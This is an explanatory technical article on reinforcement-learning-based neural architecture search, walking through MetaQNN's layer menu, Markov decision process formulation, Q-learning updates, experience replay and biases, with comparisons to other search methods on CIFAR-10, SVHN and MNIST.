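# Reinforcement learning as a designer of neural networks, and what it shows about AI doing machine-learning research

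## The job being automated: choosing the layers of an image-recognition network

Neural architecture search is the automatic design of neural networks. A program proposes an arrangement of layers, trains the resulting network, measures its accuracy, and uses the measurement to decide what to propose next. Attempts at this go back to the 1980s, but the current line of work dates from November 2016, when two groups, within days of each other, published searches that used reinforcement learning. *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning* (Baker, Gupta and colleagues, 2016), from MIT, introduced MetaQNN, a program that builds an image-recognition network one layer at a time. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), from Google, described a neural network trained to write descriptions of other networks.

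Designing networks is part of a machine-learning researcher's job, so these programs are also early cases of AI doing AI research. MetaQNN is the easier of the two to follow because it uses only standard parts and its list of choices fits on a single page. Readers first need some idea of what those choices are.

### What the layers do

The network receives a small colour photograph as a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, with a red, a green and a blue value at each point, or 3,072 numbers in all. It has to turn these numbers into a label such as "frog" or "truck". It does this in stages, called layers, and each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the results on. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images in 2016, most of that arithmetic consists of sliding small filters across the picture.

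A filter is a small grid of numbers, such as 3 by 3. The convolution layer places it over one corner of the image, multiplies each filter value by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products and records the total. Then it shifts the filter and repeats this until it has covered the image. The totals form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. One filter might pick out vertical edges, another a patch of green beside a patch of brown. Filters in the next layer slide over these maps, so they can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner.

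The designer chooses three things about each convolution layer. Filter size is the width of the small grid (often called the "receptive field" in papers). Stride is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. A stride of 2 skips every other position, which roughly halves the width and height of the map. The number of filters sets how many different patterns the layer can detect, commonly between a few dozen and a few hundred.

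Pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping one number, usually the largest, from each small window. With a 2 by 2 window and a stride of 2, a 32 by 32 map becomes 16 by 16. This saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the original picture. But as Baker and colleagues point out, five such layers in a row reduce the map to a single point, after which further pooling is meaningless.

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every number from the layer before, so the layer can combine information from the whole image at once, but it needs many adjustable numbers. If the maps have shrunk to 8 by 8 and there are 256 of them, a fully connected layer of 512 units needs about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 590,000 for another convolution layer with 256 filters of size 3 by 3. Some designs avoid needing so many by using global average pooling, which replaces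 each map with its average.

The last layer is usually a softmax, which converts one score per category into positive numbers that add up to one. People read these numbers as probabilities, and the category with the largest is the network's answer.

In *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, Snoek and colleagues (2015) used a layout they chose to be "maximally generic". It starts with two convolution layers of 96 filters each, then a pooling layer, three convolution layers of 192 filters, and a second pooling layer. Two more convolution layers of 192 filters follow, then a convolution layer with one filter per category, an averaging layer and a softmax. Nearly all the filters are 3 by 3. The mathematics doesn't require three convolution layers in the middle rather than four, or 192 filters rather than 256.

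### Weights and architecture

The numbers inside the filters are called weights, and a training program sets them, rather than a person. The first layer of that generic layout has 2,592 weights (96 filters, each covering 3 by 3 points in three colours) and the second has 82,944. The program starts with random values and shows the network labelled images. It calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that reduce it. It repeats this many times, and each full pass through the training images is called an epoch.

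A network's architecture is the number of layers, their types, their order and their settings. Training doesn't change it. The method that finds good weights can't help choose an architecture, because it relies on small changes, and no small change turns a pooling layer into a convolution layer or a seven-layer network into an eight-layer one. The straightforward way to find out which of two architectures is better is to train both and compare them.

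Some settings belong to neither category, such as the learning rate, which controls how large the nudges are. Researchers call both these settings and the architectural choices "hyperparameters". This causes some confusion in this literature, because a program that tunes learning rates for a human-designed architecture does a different job from one that produces the architecture.

### Keeping score

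A network with millions of weights can memorise the images it trains on, so its accuracy on those images is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to choose between networks. An architecture search tries to raise the validation score. Researchers don't use the test set until they have chosen a final network.

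The third set is needed because somebody who trains a thousand networks and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy has selected partly for quality and partly for luck with those particular images. Bergstra, Yamins and Cox (2012), in *Making a Science of Model Search*, saw this in an early automated search, where the winning configurations did better on validation images than on test images. Searching through more candidates leaves more room for luck. Zoph and Le therefore computed a test score only once, for the network that had done best in validation.

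Three public collections of images recur in this work:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds digits from photographs of house numbers, with 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra ones.
- MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

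None of the three datasets comes with a standard validation set. Baker and colleagues made one by setting aside 5,000 random training images, and Zoph and Le did the same for CIFAR-10. MNIST is by far the easiest of the three, and by 2016 good networks classified more than 99.5% of its images correctly. CIFAR-10 still separated good designs from mediocre ones, so most of the comparisons that matter here use it.

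### How people chose the layers

Zoph and Le describe a shift in the early 2010s from designing features to designing architectures. Before then, specialists wrote the rules for picking out edges and textures by hand. Once networks could learn those rules themselves, specialists turned to arranging the layers.

Researchers chose the layers by experiment, intuition and borrowing. Baker and colleagues write that researchers either crafted new architectures through careful experimentation or modified one of a handful of existing networks. Snoek and colleagues, for example, adapted the generic layout above from a network published the year before. Experiment could be slow. Le and Zoph (2017) say in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, a post on Google's research blog, that the company's GoogLeNet took many years of refinement from the first convolutional designs. Intuition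 is hard to pass on or check. Bergstra and colleagues complained that tuning rests on personal experience "in ways that are hard to quantify or describe", so that when one method beats another it can be difficult to tell whether it is better or only better tuned.

Le and Zoph put the number of candidates for a typical ten-layer network at about ten billion, which is too many to try them all. The options in MetaQNN give a similar figure. Three filter sizes and four filter counts make twelve kinds of convolution layer, and ten such layers in a row allow 62 billion combinations, not counting pooling. Baker and colleagues needed eight to ten days on ten graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training) to give about 2,700 networks a short training run each. At that pace, ten billion networks would take the same ten chips 80,000 to 100,000 years. Any workable search can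 therefore try only a minute fraction of the possibilities, and the difficulty is in choosing which ones.

### Automation before 2016

Genetic algorithms were the first serious attempt. They keep a population of candidates, score each one, and let the best reproduce with random mutations and exchanges of parts. The best-known version for neural networks is NEAT, which Stanley and Miikkulainen published in 2002 in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. NEAT begins with minimal networks and lets mutation add neurons and connections, so that structure and weights evolve together. It also protects new structures from competition for a while, because a new connection usually hurts performance until its weight has adjusted. On a standard control problem, balancing poles on a moving cart, NEAT was five times faster than the best method with a fixed structure.

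Those networks were tiny, however, and the approach did not carry over well to images. Verbancsics and Harguess (2013), in *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning*, applied a descendant called HyperNEAT to MNIST. HyperNEAT alone classified 23.9% of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. To reach their best result, 92.1%, they adopted the layout of LeNet-5, a convolutional network designed by people, and trained the final layers in the ordinary way. Baker and colleagues cite the resulting 7.9% error as the earlier automated result on MNIST that MetaQNN improves on. That is a weak baseline, because people had chosen the architecture and, according to the survey *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), even simple networks with ordinary training reach about 92%. According to the same survey, a later HyperNEAT method reached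 96.47% but became too slow beyond three hidden layers.

Bayesian optimisation did better. The program records every configuration it has tried and its score, fits a statistical model to that record, and uses the model to pick the next configuration to try. The variant that Bergstra and colleagues used divides past trials into the best few and the rest, then favours settings that are common among the best and rare among the rest. They applied it to a family of image classifiers with more than 200 adjustable settings, including which processing steps to use. After 800 trials on CIFAR-10, it reached 78.8% test accuracy (21.2% error). A skilled human working with the same kind of model had reached 79.1%, a difference within the 0.8-point margin of error, and 2,000 random trials had reached 76.6%.

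Baker and colleagues compare that 21.2% with MetaQNN's 6.92% error on CIFAR-10. Much of the gap probably comes from the type of classifier rather than the search method. The classifiers in the older study had only a few layers, and their filters were random patterns or processed patches of images, whereas a convolutional network learns its filters through training. The human expert could not get below about 21% error with the older kind of classifier either.

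A harder comparison is with programs that tuned the training of a convolutional network and left its layers alone. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) adjusted nine settings of a network that an expert had already tuned to 18% error on CIFAR-10, and reported an error of 14.98%. That figure is uncertain, since *Hyperband* (2016), a paper on faster tuning methods, mentions a failed attempt to reproduce it with the winning settings. But the approach worked again three years later, when Snoek and colleagues tuned the training of their generic layout and reduced the error to 6.37%, slightly better than MetaQNN's later result. The half-point difference should not count for much, because the two projects altered their training images differently. By 2015 a program could get excellent results from an architecture designed by a human,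 but no program had convincingly produced a competitive architecture of its own.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the consequences of its decisions. The program is called the *agent*, the situation it is in is the *state*, each choice open to it there is an *action*, and the *reward* is a number that measures how well things went. In a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a move of the joystick, and the reward the points scored. The agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that have tended to earn high rewards, without being shown the correct move. By 2016, this method had produced programs that played Atari games and Go at a high level.

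MetaQNN treats network design as a game of this sort. The state is, roughly, the layer just chosen and its depth in the network. The action is to choose the next layer or stop. The reward is the finished network's validation accuracy. The agent receives it only after the last choice and a full round of training, so it has to learn which of perhaps a dozen choices improved the accuracy.

This involves two learning processes, one inside the other. Each network learns its weights from images, and the agent uses the networks' scores to learn which layers to choose. A network that takes most of an hour to train gives the agent only one data point.

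The first thing to explain is how the agent uses a few thousand such data points to find better designs. The second is whether the method is reliable, since a search that begins with random choices might find its best network through one lucky run. The method also has to beat random search, because picking architectures at random from the same menu and keeping the best is easy and sometimes works well. We need those answers to judge how much a program that picks layers has to do with a program that does research.

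## Step one: describing network design as a sequence of choices

Before an agent can learn to design networks, someone has to define design as a game with definite positions, moves and an end. Baker and colleagues described it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for a series of decisions in which each one affects the situation for the next.

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward rule, and transition probabilities. These probabilities are written p(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because they can depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. Chess is close to this, since a player who takes over a game halfway through can look at the board and, apart from a few details such as castling rights,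 doesn't need to know how the pieces got there. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this condition as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Whoever sets up the problem must therefore decide what goes into the state, and MetaQNN's designers included rather little.

### States and actions

In MetaQNN, the state describes the type, settings and depth (position in the network) of the layer the agent has just added, and roughly how large the image is at that point. The action is the choice of the next layer or an ending. Suppose the fourth layer is a convolution with 128 filters of size 3 and feature maps 16 points wide. The state is then "convolution, size 3, 128 filters, depth 4, width 8 or more". If the agent picks pooling with a 2 by 2 window and a stride of 2, the state becomes "pooling, window 2, stride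 2, depth 5, width 8 or more". A complete design is a path from the start to an ending, where the agent receives its reward.

The agent chooses from this menu:

| Layer | Permitted settings | Where the agent may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Filter size 1, 3 or 5; 64, 128, 256 or 512 filters; stride always 1 | Anywhere before the first fully connected layer |
| Pooling | Window 5 with stride 3, window 3 with stride 2, or window 2 with stride 2 | Before the first fully connected layer, but never directly after another pooling layer |
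| Fully connected | 128, 256 or 512 units | Only when the maps are less than 8 wide; at most two, the second no larger than the first |
| Ending | Softmax or global average pooling | Softmax after any layer; global average pooling only before any fully connected layer |

A filter of size 1 combines the values that different maps (or colours) have at a single position. It can't detect a shape, because it covers only that position, but it can, for example, turn red, green and blue into a more useful set of colours.

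The original paper gives the permitted depth as "< 12", but layers are evidently counted from zero, because four of the five best designs for SVHN have twelve layers before the softmax. A follow-up paper, *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search using Performance Prediction* (Baker, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), gives the range as 1 to 12 layers for SVHN and, with a raised limit, 1 to 18 for CIFAR-10.

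After a convolution layer whose maps are at least 8 wide, the agent has 17 options: twelve kinds of convolution, three kinds of pooling and two ways to end the network. Once the maps are less than 8 wide, it can also choose from three fully connected layers, for a total of 20 options.

### The reasons for the rules

The state includes the depth, which every action increases by one, so no path can visit a state twice. Without depth in the state, adding a convolution layer identical to the previous one would return the agent to the same state, and it could repeat this forever. Every path also ends, because the agent must stop at the maximum depth. It may also stop after any earlier layer, so it learns to choose the length of the network.

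The ban on consecutive pooling layers removes designs that are equivalent to using a single larger pooling layer. For example, taking the largest value in each 2 by 2 window, and then doing the same to the result, gives the same output as one 4 by 4 window with a stride of 4. The single layer may already be an option, which makes the design a duplicate, or, as Baker and colleagues note, it could lie outside the settings they had chosen to allow.

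The rules on fully connected layers keep the number of weights down. A fully connected layer of 512 units would need 134 million weights if its input were 256 maps of 32 by 32 points, but only 6.4 million if those maps were 7 by 7. After a fully connected layer, the agent may only add another one or finish with a softmax. This makes sense because the layer's output is a plain list of numbers, without rows or columns for a filter to slide across.

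A filter or pooling window also may not be larger than the feature maps it works on. Baker and colleagues write that they imposed most of their restrictions to make the search converge faster on limited hardware, and that the method doesn't depend on them.

### Keeping track of the image size

To apply the size rules, the agent needs to know how far the network has shrunk the image. Recording the exact width would multiply the number of states, so MetaQNN sorts widths into three bins: 8 or more, 4 to 7, and 1 to 3.

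A side effect of this binning is that the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with two networks whose maps are 18 and 14 points wide. Both widths fall into the top bin, so the networks are in the same state if their latest layers match in type, settings and depth. If the agent then adds a pooling layer with a 2 by 2 window and a stride of 2 to each, the first network's width falls from 18 to 9, which is still in the top bin, and the second's falls from 14 to 7, which is in the middle bin.

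The same thing can happen when networks shrink a 32 by 32 image. Pooling with a window of 2 gives maps 16 wide, while pooling with a window of 5 and a stride of 3 gives maps 10 wide. If both networks then add the same convolution layer, they reach the same state. Pooling again with a window of 2 reduces the widths to 8 and 5, and only the network with maps 5 wide is then allowed to use fully connected layers.

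An earlier choice determines the width, so anyone with the full list of layers could work it out. But the state doesn't record that choice, and Baker and colleagues treat the outcome as random, which is why they need transition probabilities. Their learning method, Q-learning, can handle uncertain transitions.

### How large the space is

There are 62 billion possible stacks of ten convolution layers, and the search trained 2,700 networks, or about one for every 23 million of those stacks. The search space also includes networks with pooling or fully connected layers and networks of other lengths.

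There are far fewer states than the billions of possible designs. With a limit of twelve layers, there are at most 432 convolution states (twelve kinds, twelve depths and three size bins), 108 pooling states and 72 fully connected states, or about 600 in total. Raising the limit to 18 gives about 900. Each state allows at most 20 actions, so the agent has fewer than 20,000 state-action pairs to learn about. If networks average eight layers, 2,700 of them contain more than 20,000 choices, so the agent can try many of the pairs several times.

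The higher limit for CIFAR-10 increased the number of possible convolution-only stacks of maximum length from about 9 × 10¹² to about 3 × 10¹⁹, but the number of networks trained stayed the same. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agent did not explore this larger space for long enough. They offer this as one reason why their best CIFAR-10 network was one to two percentage points ahead of the next four.

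### One design, layer by layer

That best network, with 6.92% test error, has eight layers before its softmax. The sizes and weight counts below follow from the published list of layers. The number of weights in a convolution layer is the filter's area times the number of incoming maps times the number of filters.

| Step | Layer chosen | Result | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Image | 3 colours, 32 × 32 | none |
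| 1 | Convolution, 512 filters of size 5 | 512 maps, 32 × 32 | 38,400 |
| 2 | Convolution, 256 filters of size 3 | 256 maps, 32 × 32 | 1,179,648 |
| 3 | Convolution, 256 filters of size 5 | 256 maps, 32 × 32 | 1,638,400 |
| 4 | Convolution, 256 filters of size 3 | 256 maps, 32 × 32 | 589,824 |
| 5 | Pooling, window 5, stride 3 | 256 maps, 10 × 10 | none |
| 6 | Convolution, 512 filters of size 3 | 512 maps, 10 × 10 | 1,179,648 |
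| 7 | Convolution, 512 filters of size 5 | 512 maps, 10 × 10 | 6,553,600 |
| 8 | Pooling, window 2, stride 2 | 512 maps, 5 × 5 | none |
| End | Softmax | 10 probabilities | 128,000 |

The program surrounds each map with a border of zeros, known as padding, so that a filter can be centered on the outermost points. This keeps the convolution layers from shrinking the maps. Without padding, the design would be impossible, because the first four layers would cut the width to 20, pooling would cut it to 6, and layer 6 would leave maps 4 points wide, too narrow for the size-5 filters of layer 7.

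The six convolution layers have 11.18 million weights in total, more than half of them in layer 7. Baker and colleagues publish the same total, so their figure seems to leave out the softmax layer. The maps stay in the top size bin until the second pooling layer reduces them to 5 by 5. The agent could have added a fully connected layer only after that, and it chose to stop instead.

### What the agent has no record of

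At step 5 of this design, the state is "pooling, window 5, stride 3, depth 5, width 8 or more", which leaves out the four convolution layers underneath. If all four had used 64 filters of size 1 instead, no filter in the network would have compared a pixel with its neighbours, and the next layer would receive 64 maps rather than 256. A human designer would probably want a different layer 6 in that case, but the agent would be in the same state and would rank its options the same way.

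MetaQNN's state also leaves out how many weights the network has so far, how many pooling layers it has used, and whether its filters have been getting larger or smaller. The network's final accuracy may depend on any of these, so the state is not truly Markov by the textbook's definition. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they instead assume a layer that works well in one network will probably work well in others. They justify this by noting that deep networks learn simple features in their early layers and build more complex ones from them in later layers. On this view, a fifth layer does a similar job in most networks. *Practical Block-wise Neural Network Architecture Generation* (2017) made the same assumption in a search for small blocks of layers that the program repeats to form a network.

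If the state instead included every earlier layer, the agent would hardly ever reach the same state twice. There are 1,728 ways to choose three convolution layers and 20,736 ways to choose four. After 2,700 networks, an agent exploring at random would usually be in a new state by the fourth layer, with no past results to use.

Wistuba (2017) ran into this problem in *Finding Competitive Network Architectures Within a Day Using UCT*. The menu was nearly the same as MetaQNN's, but the state listed all the layers so far. The search method, UCT, comes from game-playing programs and builds a tree of possible moves. In its basic form, it has to try every action in a state once before repeating any, so with only a few hundred networks to try, it would have spent most of its time on first tries. Wistuba therefore tested two ways of sharing results between different partial networks, and the comparison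 gives some idea of how much a search loses when the state leaves out the earlier layers.

One method pooled results from all networks with the same depth, size bin and number of fully connected layers. The other used a statistical model to predict accuracy from the number of weights in each layer so far, the total number of weights and the current image size. After one day on one GPU, the first method found a network with 90.23% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the second found one with 91.20%. Choosing at random gave 84.97%. Wistuba attributes the pooled method's slower progress to its having less information about the previous layers.

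This is weak evidence that ignoring most of the earlier layers lowers accuracy. The pooled method did better on MNIST (99.69% against 99.51%), and the two methods differ in more than what they record about earlier layers. The five best CIFAR-10 networks from the more informed search also ranged from 89.16% to 92.07%, so a gap of one point between two individual networks could easily be luck. The CIFAR-10 figures do suggest that ignoring most of the earlier layers doesn't ruin a search, since the pooled method still beat random choice by more than five points.

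In the follow-up, Baker and colleagues trained 1,000 networks drawn from MetaQNN's menu and tried to predict each one's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from its number of layers and number of weights. These explained about 27% of the variation, so most of it must come from something other than overall size, such as which layers a network has and in what order, or from chance in training. The result doesn't separate the effects of individual layers from those of combinations, many of which MetaQNN would miss.

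Other searches, such as *LayerNAS* (2023), make a stronger assumption. LayerNAS fixes the earlier layers while it searches for the next one, on the premise that changing the previous layer could not improve the result further. According to the paper, several earlier searches relied on this premise without stating it. MetaQNN, by contrast, starts each network from the first layer, so it can revise early choices when later results are poor.

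Ten years later, researchers still describe architecture search as a Markov decision process, but the state now includes more information. In the layer-by-layer version in *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026), the state includes every layer chosen so far and a running total of the network's resource use. The survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes the usual agent as a neural network that produces a design step by step, often a recurrent network or a Transformer, both of which can take earlier choices into account. A table can't hold that many states, so these agents have to estimate the value of states they have never seen. Baker and colleagues suggested this kind of estimation for larger spaces, but MetaQNN uses a table.

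### What people decided beforehand

Baker and colleagues chose the types of layer, the permitted settings, the maximum depth and the rules about layer order before the search began, and the agent could not change them. Their code keeps these choices in a separate file for each experiment, according to Ecosyste.ms' *MetaQNN Codebase* (2016), a copy of the project's instructions. They also set a single training recipe for every network, which the agent could not change either. It included a dropout layer after every two layers. Dropout switches off random units during training to discourage the network from memorising images.

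Such decisions can change which designs a search finds. Wistuba noticed that the one-day search had settled on networks of only seven layers because it had learned to use many pooling layers, which quickly shrank the image until little was left to process. For a five-day search, Wistuba allowed pooling only after at least three convolution layers, gradually raised the minimum length, and chose the final network from those with more than twelve layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.20% to 93.55%. Some of that gain may have come from the extra computing time, but a person had also diagnosed the problem and changed the rules.

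The most important option MetaQNN lacked was the skip connection, which carries a layer's output past one or more of the following layers and combines it with a later result. Skip connections make very deep networks much easier to train, and people had already introduced them by hand. In Baker and colleagues' published comparison, a network with skip connections and 1,001 layers had an error of 4.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.92% for MetaQNN. MetaQNN couldn't have found that network, because each of its actions places a layer on top of the previous one, and it was limited to 18 layers.

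Adding skip connections to MetaQNN's menu would have taken more than one extra row, because the agent would have to specify which earlier layer each connection starts from, and MetaQNN's state doesn't include the earlier layers. Zoph and Le's program could propose skip connections, but its designers had also built in that option beforehand. Some recent systems have no fixed menu of layers. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), for example, an action is an edit to the source code.

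## Step two: learning from each trained network

MetaQNN's agent keeps what it has learned in a table, with one number for each action in each state, or fewer than 20,000 numbers in all. Each number is a Q-value, an estimate of the best final accuracy the agent can reach after taking that action in that state. If "add this pooling layer" has a Q-value of 0.74, the agent estimates 74% accuracy for a network that gets the pooling layer and then the best later layers it knows of. Baker and colleagues set every Q-value to 0.5 at the start. The search then repeats the same four steps about 2,700 times:

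1. The agent designs a network layer by layer. For each layer it takes either a random action or the action with the highest Q-value, and random actions become rarer as the search goes on.
2. The program gives the network a short training run and measures its validation accuracy.
3. It stores the list of layers and the accuracy in a memory, from which it never deletes anything.
4. It draws 100 networks at random from the memory and updates the Q-value of every choice in each of them, from the last choice back to the first.

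If the agent designs a network that it has already tried, the program skips the training and reuses the stored accuracy.

### The update rule

Perfect Q-values, written Q*, would satisfy Bellman's equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

As before, s, a and s′ are the state, the action and the next state, and r is the reward for that step. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ (gamma) sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. E is the average over everything that could follow, because the same action can lead to different size bins. An action is therefore worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best action after it.

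Solving the equation directly would require the accuracy of every network in the search space. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, instead corrects its estimates a little with each new result:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α (alpha) sets what fraction of the gap between the old value and the new evidence in the square brackets each update closes. It is separate from the learning rate used to train each network's weights. Baker and colleagues set α to 0.01, so an update keeps 99% of the old value. With a rate close to 1, a single lucky or unlucky result would overwrite almost everything the agent had learned about a choice.

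They set γ to 1 to avoid favouring short-term rewards. In this search, a lower value would penalise longer networks, because the only reward comes at the end. With γ at 0.99, a network with four extra layers would need an accuracy about 4% higher, in relative terms, to have the same discounted value at the point where the two designs diverge.

The reward r is zero for every action except the one that ends the network. No state follows that action, so the brackets contain only the network's accuracy.

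Suppose a network has a good third layer and a bad fourth one. Because of the maximum, the update for the third layer uses the best fourth layer in the table, not the one this network had, so the bad choice doesn't count against the good one. The agent can therefore learn about good designs while it is still choosing layers at random. Baker and colleagues note that the estimates approach Q* in a well-formulated problem if the agent samples every transition infinitely many times. A search of 2,700 networks falls far short of that, and its states also leave out most of the earlier layers.

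### A worked example

Suppose the first network in a search has eight layers and scores 0.88. The agent updates the ending first:

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.88 = 0.5038

Next comes the choice of layer 8. Its reward is zero, and the best action in the state that follows is now the ending, at 0.5038:

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5038 = 0.500038

Each step back makes the change a hundred times smaller, so a single update says almost nothing about the early layers. At this point, however, the memory contains only one network, and all 100 draws return it. The update rule then gives these values:

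| Choice | After one update | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | 0.5038 | 0.741 |
| Layer 8 | 0.500038 | 0.602 |
| Layer 7 | 0.50000038 | 0.532 |
| Layer 6 | 0.5000000038 | 0.508 |
| Layer 1 | 0.5000 | 0.500 |

Each update closes 1% of the remaining gap between the ending's value and 0.88. After 100 updates, 37% of the original gap is left and the value is 0.74. The values for earlier layers rise later because each can rise only after the value that follows it does.

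Updating from the last choice to the first shortens this wait. Jiang, Li and Xue (2024), in *A Tighter Convergence Proof of Reverse Experience Replay*, explain that each value then uses the latest estimate of the next one. In forward order, layer 8 would use the ending's value from before the update, and the reward would take nine passes to affect layer 1. But at MetaQNN's learning rate the benefit is small. After 100 passes in forward order, layer 8's value would be 0.600 instead of 0.602. This fits the analysis by Jiang and colleagues, in which reverse order helps more with larger learning rates and longer sequences.

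### Why the agent replays old networks

Without replay, the agent would make one update for each choice in each new network. Each network has up to eight layers and an ending, so the whole search would produce about 24,000 updates, little more than one for each number in the table. Most values would finish within a fraction of a percentage point of 0.5, and the agent would be choosing between them based on tiny differences. Replay raises the total to about 2.4 million updates, an average of more than 120 per number, without extra training runs, because the added updates require only arithmetic.

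The draws don't treat all networks equally. The agent replays the first network 100 times in the first round, about 50 times in the second, about 33 times in the third, and so on. The nth network can expect

100 × (1/n + 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/2,700)

replays over the whole search. That is about 848 for the first network, 330 for the hundredth, 59 for the 1,500th and 4 for the 2,600th. The agent picks the layers of the first 1,500 networks entirely at random, and these random designs account for about 88% of all replays. New results also take a while to have any effect. With 2,000 networks in memory, the chance that the next 100 draws include the newest one is only about 5%.

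It is hard to judge how much this matters. The Q-value of an ending can become outdated even though the stored accuracies remain valid, since the same layers would score about the same if the program trained them again. Networks with different early layers may end in the same state, and the ending's Q-value is roughly an average of their accuracies. As the agent gets better at choosing early layers, the networks that reach that state improve, but the records of poor random designs keep pulling the average down.

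*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether favouring recent records helps, mostly on simulated humanoid robots. It helped considerably when the learner replayed few records for each new step, and made little difference when it replayed many. MetaQNN replays roughly 100 old choices for each new one, so it probably lost little by drawing them evenly. The comparison is loose, though, because the robot controllers used neural networks where MetaQNN uses a table.

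### Layers the agent has not tried

An action that the agent has never taken stays at exactly 0.5. Whether that makes it attractive depends on how well networks usually do.

If the trained networks usually score above 0.5, the Q-values of actions the agent has tried rise above those of untried ones. An agent that follows its Q-values will then return to the first option that worked reasonably well. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives a minimal example, with one state and two actions that earn 0.1 and 1. Both values start at zero, and the agent always takes the action with the higher value, choosing at random when they are equal. Half the time it starts with the worse action, whose value then rises above zero, so it never tries the other. The same can happen in MetaQNN if the agent has to choose between a familiar layer that leads to 80% accuracy and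 an untried one that would lead to 90%.

If networks usually score below 0.5, the values of familiar actions fall instead, and the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Some designers produce this effect deliberately by starting with very high values. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes this technique and its drawback, which is that values set too high take a long time to correct. If MetaQNN's values had started at 1, the value of an ending that really gives 0.88 would still be 0.92 after 100 updates.

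On SVHN, the street-number dataset, the random networks averaged 52.25% accuracy, so a starting value of 0.5 was close to neutral. By the last stage of the search, the average was 88.02%. An untried layer still valued at 0.5 ranks well below layers valued near 0.88, so the agent is unlikely to try it except through a random action.

The starting value of 0.5 can also hide bad results. An early layer's value moves towards the highest value of any action in the next state, and actions the agent hasn't tried still have a value of 0.5. Until the agent has tried every action there, the early layer's value can't fall below 0.5, however badly the networks containing it perform.

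### Why the maximum is too high

Q-values contain errors, and the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be one that is too high. Suppose a state offers 20 actions that would all really lead to 80% accuracy, but each estimate is off by some random amount of up to 5 points either way. The highest estimate will then average about 84.5%. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite the general formula, which Thrun and Schwartz published in 1993. With a discount of 1, m equally good actions, and errors spread evenly between −e and +e, the average excess is

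e × (m − 1) / (m + 1)

MetaQNN has several sources of error. Measuring accuracy on 5,000 validation images gives an uncertainty of about half a percentage point for a network near 88%, and the random initial weights add some more. The largest source may be that the state leaves out earlier layers.

If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still rank its options correctly, but Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice the errors differ between states and that updates pass them back to earlier choices. In some of the Atari games they tested, a Q-learning program's scores dropped when its overestimates began. In MetaQNN, the formula implies a larger overestimate for actions that lead to more options. Adding a convolution layer usually leads to a state with 17 or 20 options, while adding a fully connected layer of 128 units leads to a state with two. Ending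 the network leads to none, so its value isn't inflated in this way. The bias should therefore make the agent favour adding layers over ending the network.

The usual remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of values, using one to choose the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. An action overvalued by chance in the first set will probably not be overvalued in the second. In the Atari programs, van Hasselt and colleagues used an older copy of the same neural network as the second set. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), this removes only part of the bias. MetaQNN uses the ordinary rule with one table. If it had used two, each would have received about half of the updates.

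### Credit that arrives late

Because only a finished network earns a reward, the agent learns the value of stopping much sooner than the value of going on. For example, one network might stop at a given state and score 0.80, while another adds four more layers from the same state and scores 0.90. After 100 updates from each network, the value of stopping is 0.69, but the value of adding the first of the four layers is only 0.502, even though it leads to the better network. After 1,000 updates from each, the values are 0.80 and 0.89, so the agent would correctly choose to add the layer.

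Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. *Practical Block-wise Neural Network Architecture Generation* introduced BlockQNN, a Q-learning search for small blocks of layers, and argues that earlier searches such as MetaQNN suffered from this problem. According to the paper, the value of ending the network is far higher than the value of other choices early in training, so the agent tends to stop after a few layers and learning starts slowly.

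MetaQNN is partly protected against a preference for stopping early, because its agent designs the first 1,500 networks without using the Q-values. By the time the values begin to guide its choices, it has replayed 150,000 stored networks. The published designs don't show whether this was enough. The five best networks for SVHN have 10 to 12 layers out of a permitted 12, so the agent clearly didn't stop adding layers too soon in that search. The five best for CIFAR-10 have only 7 to 9 layers out of a permitted 18. That could reflect a remaining preference for stopping early, but very deep networks without skip connections are also harder to train, especially in a short run.

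BlockQNN addresses this with reward shaping, which means adding rewards to speed up learning. Once the program has the block's final accuracy r, it gives each intermediate step a reward of r/T, where T is the number of steps in the block. The agent can then learn about early choices before the final reward has propagated back to them.

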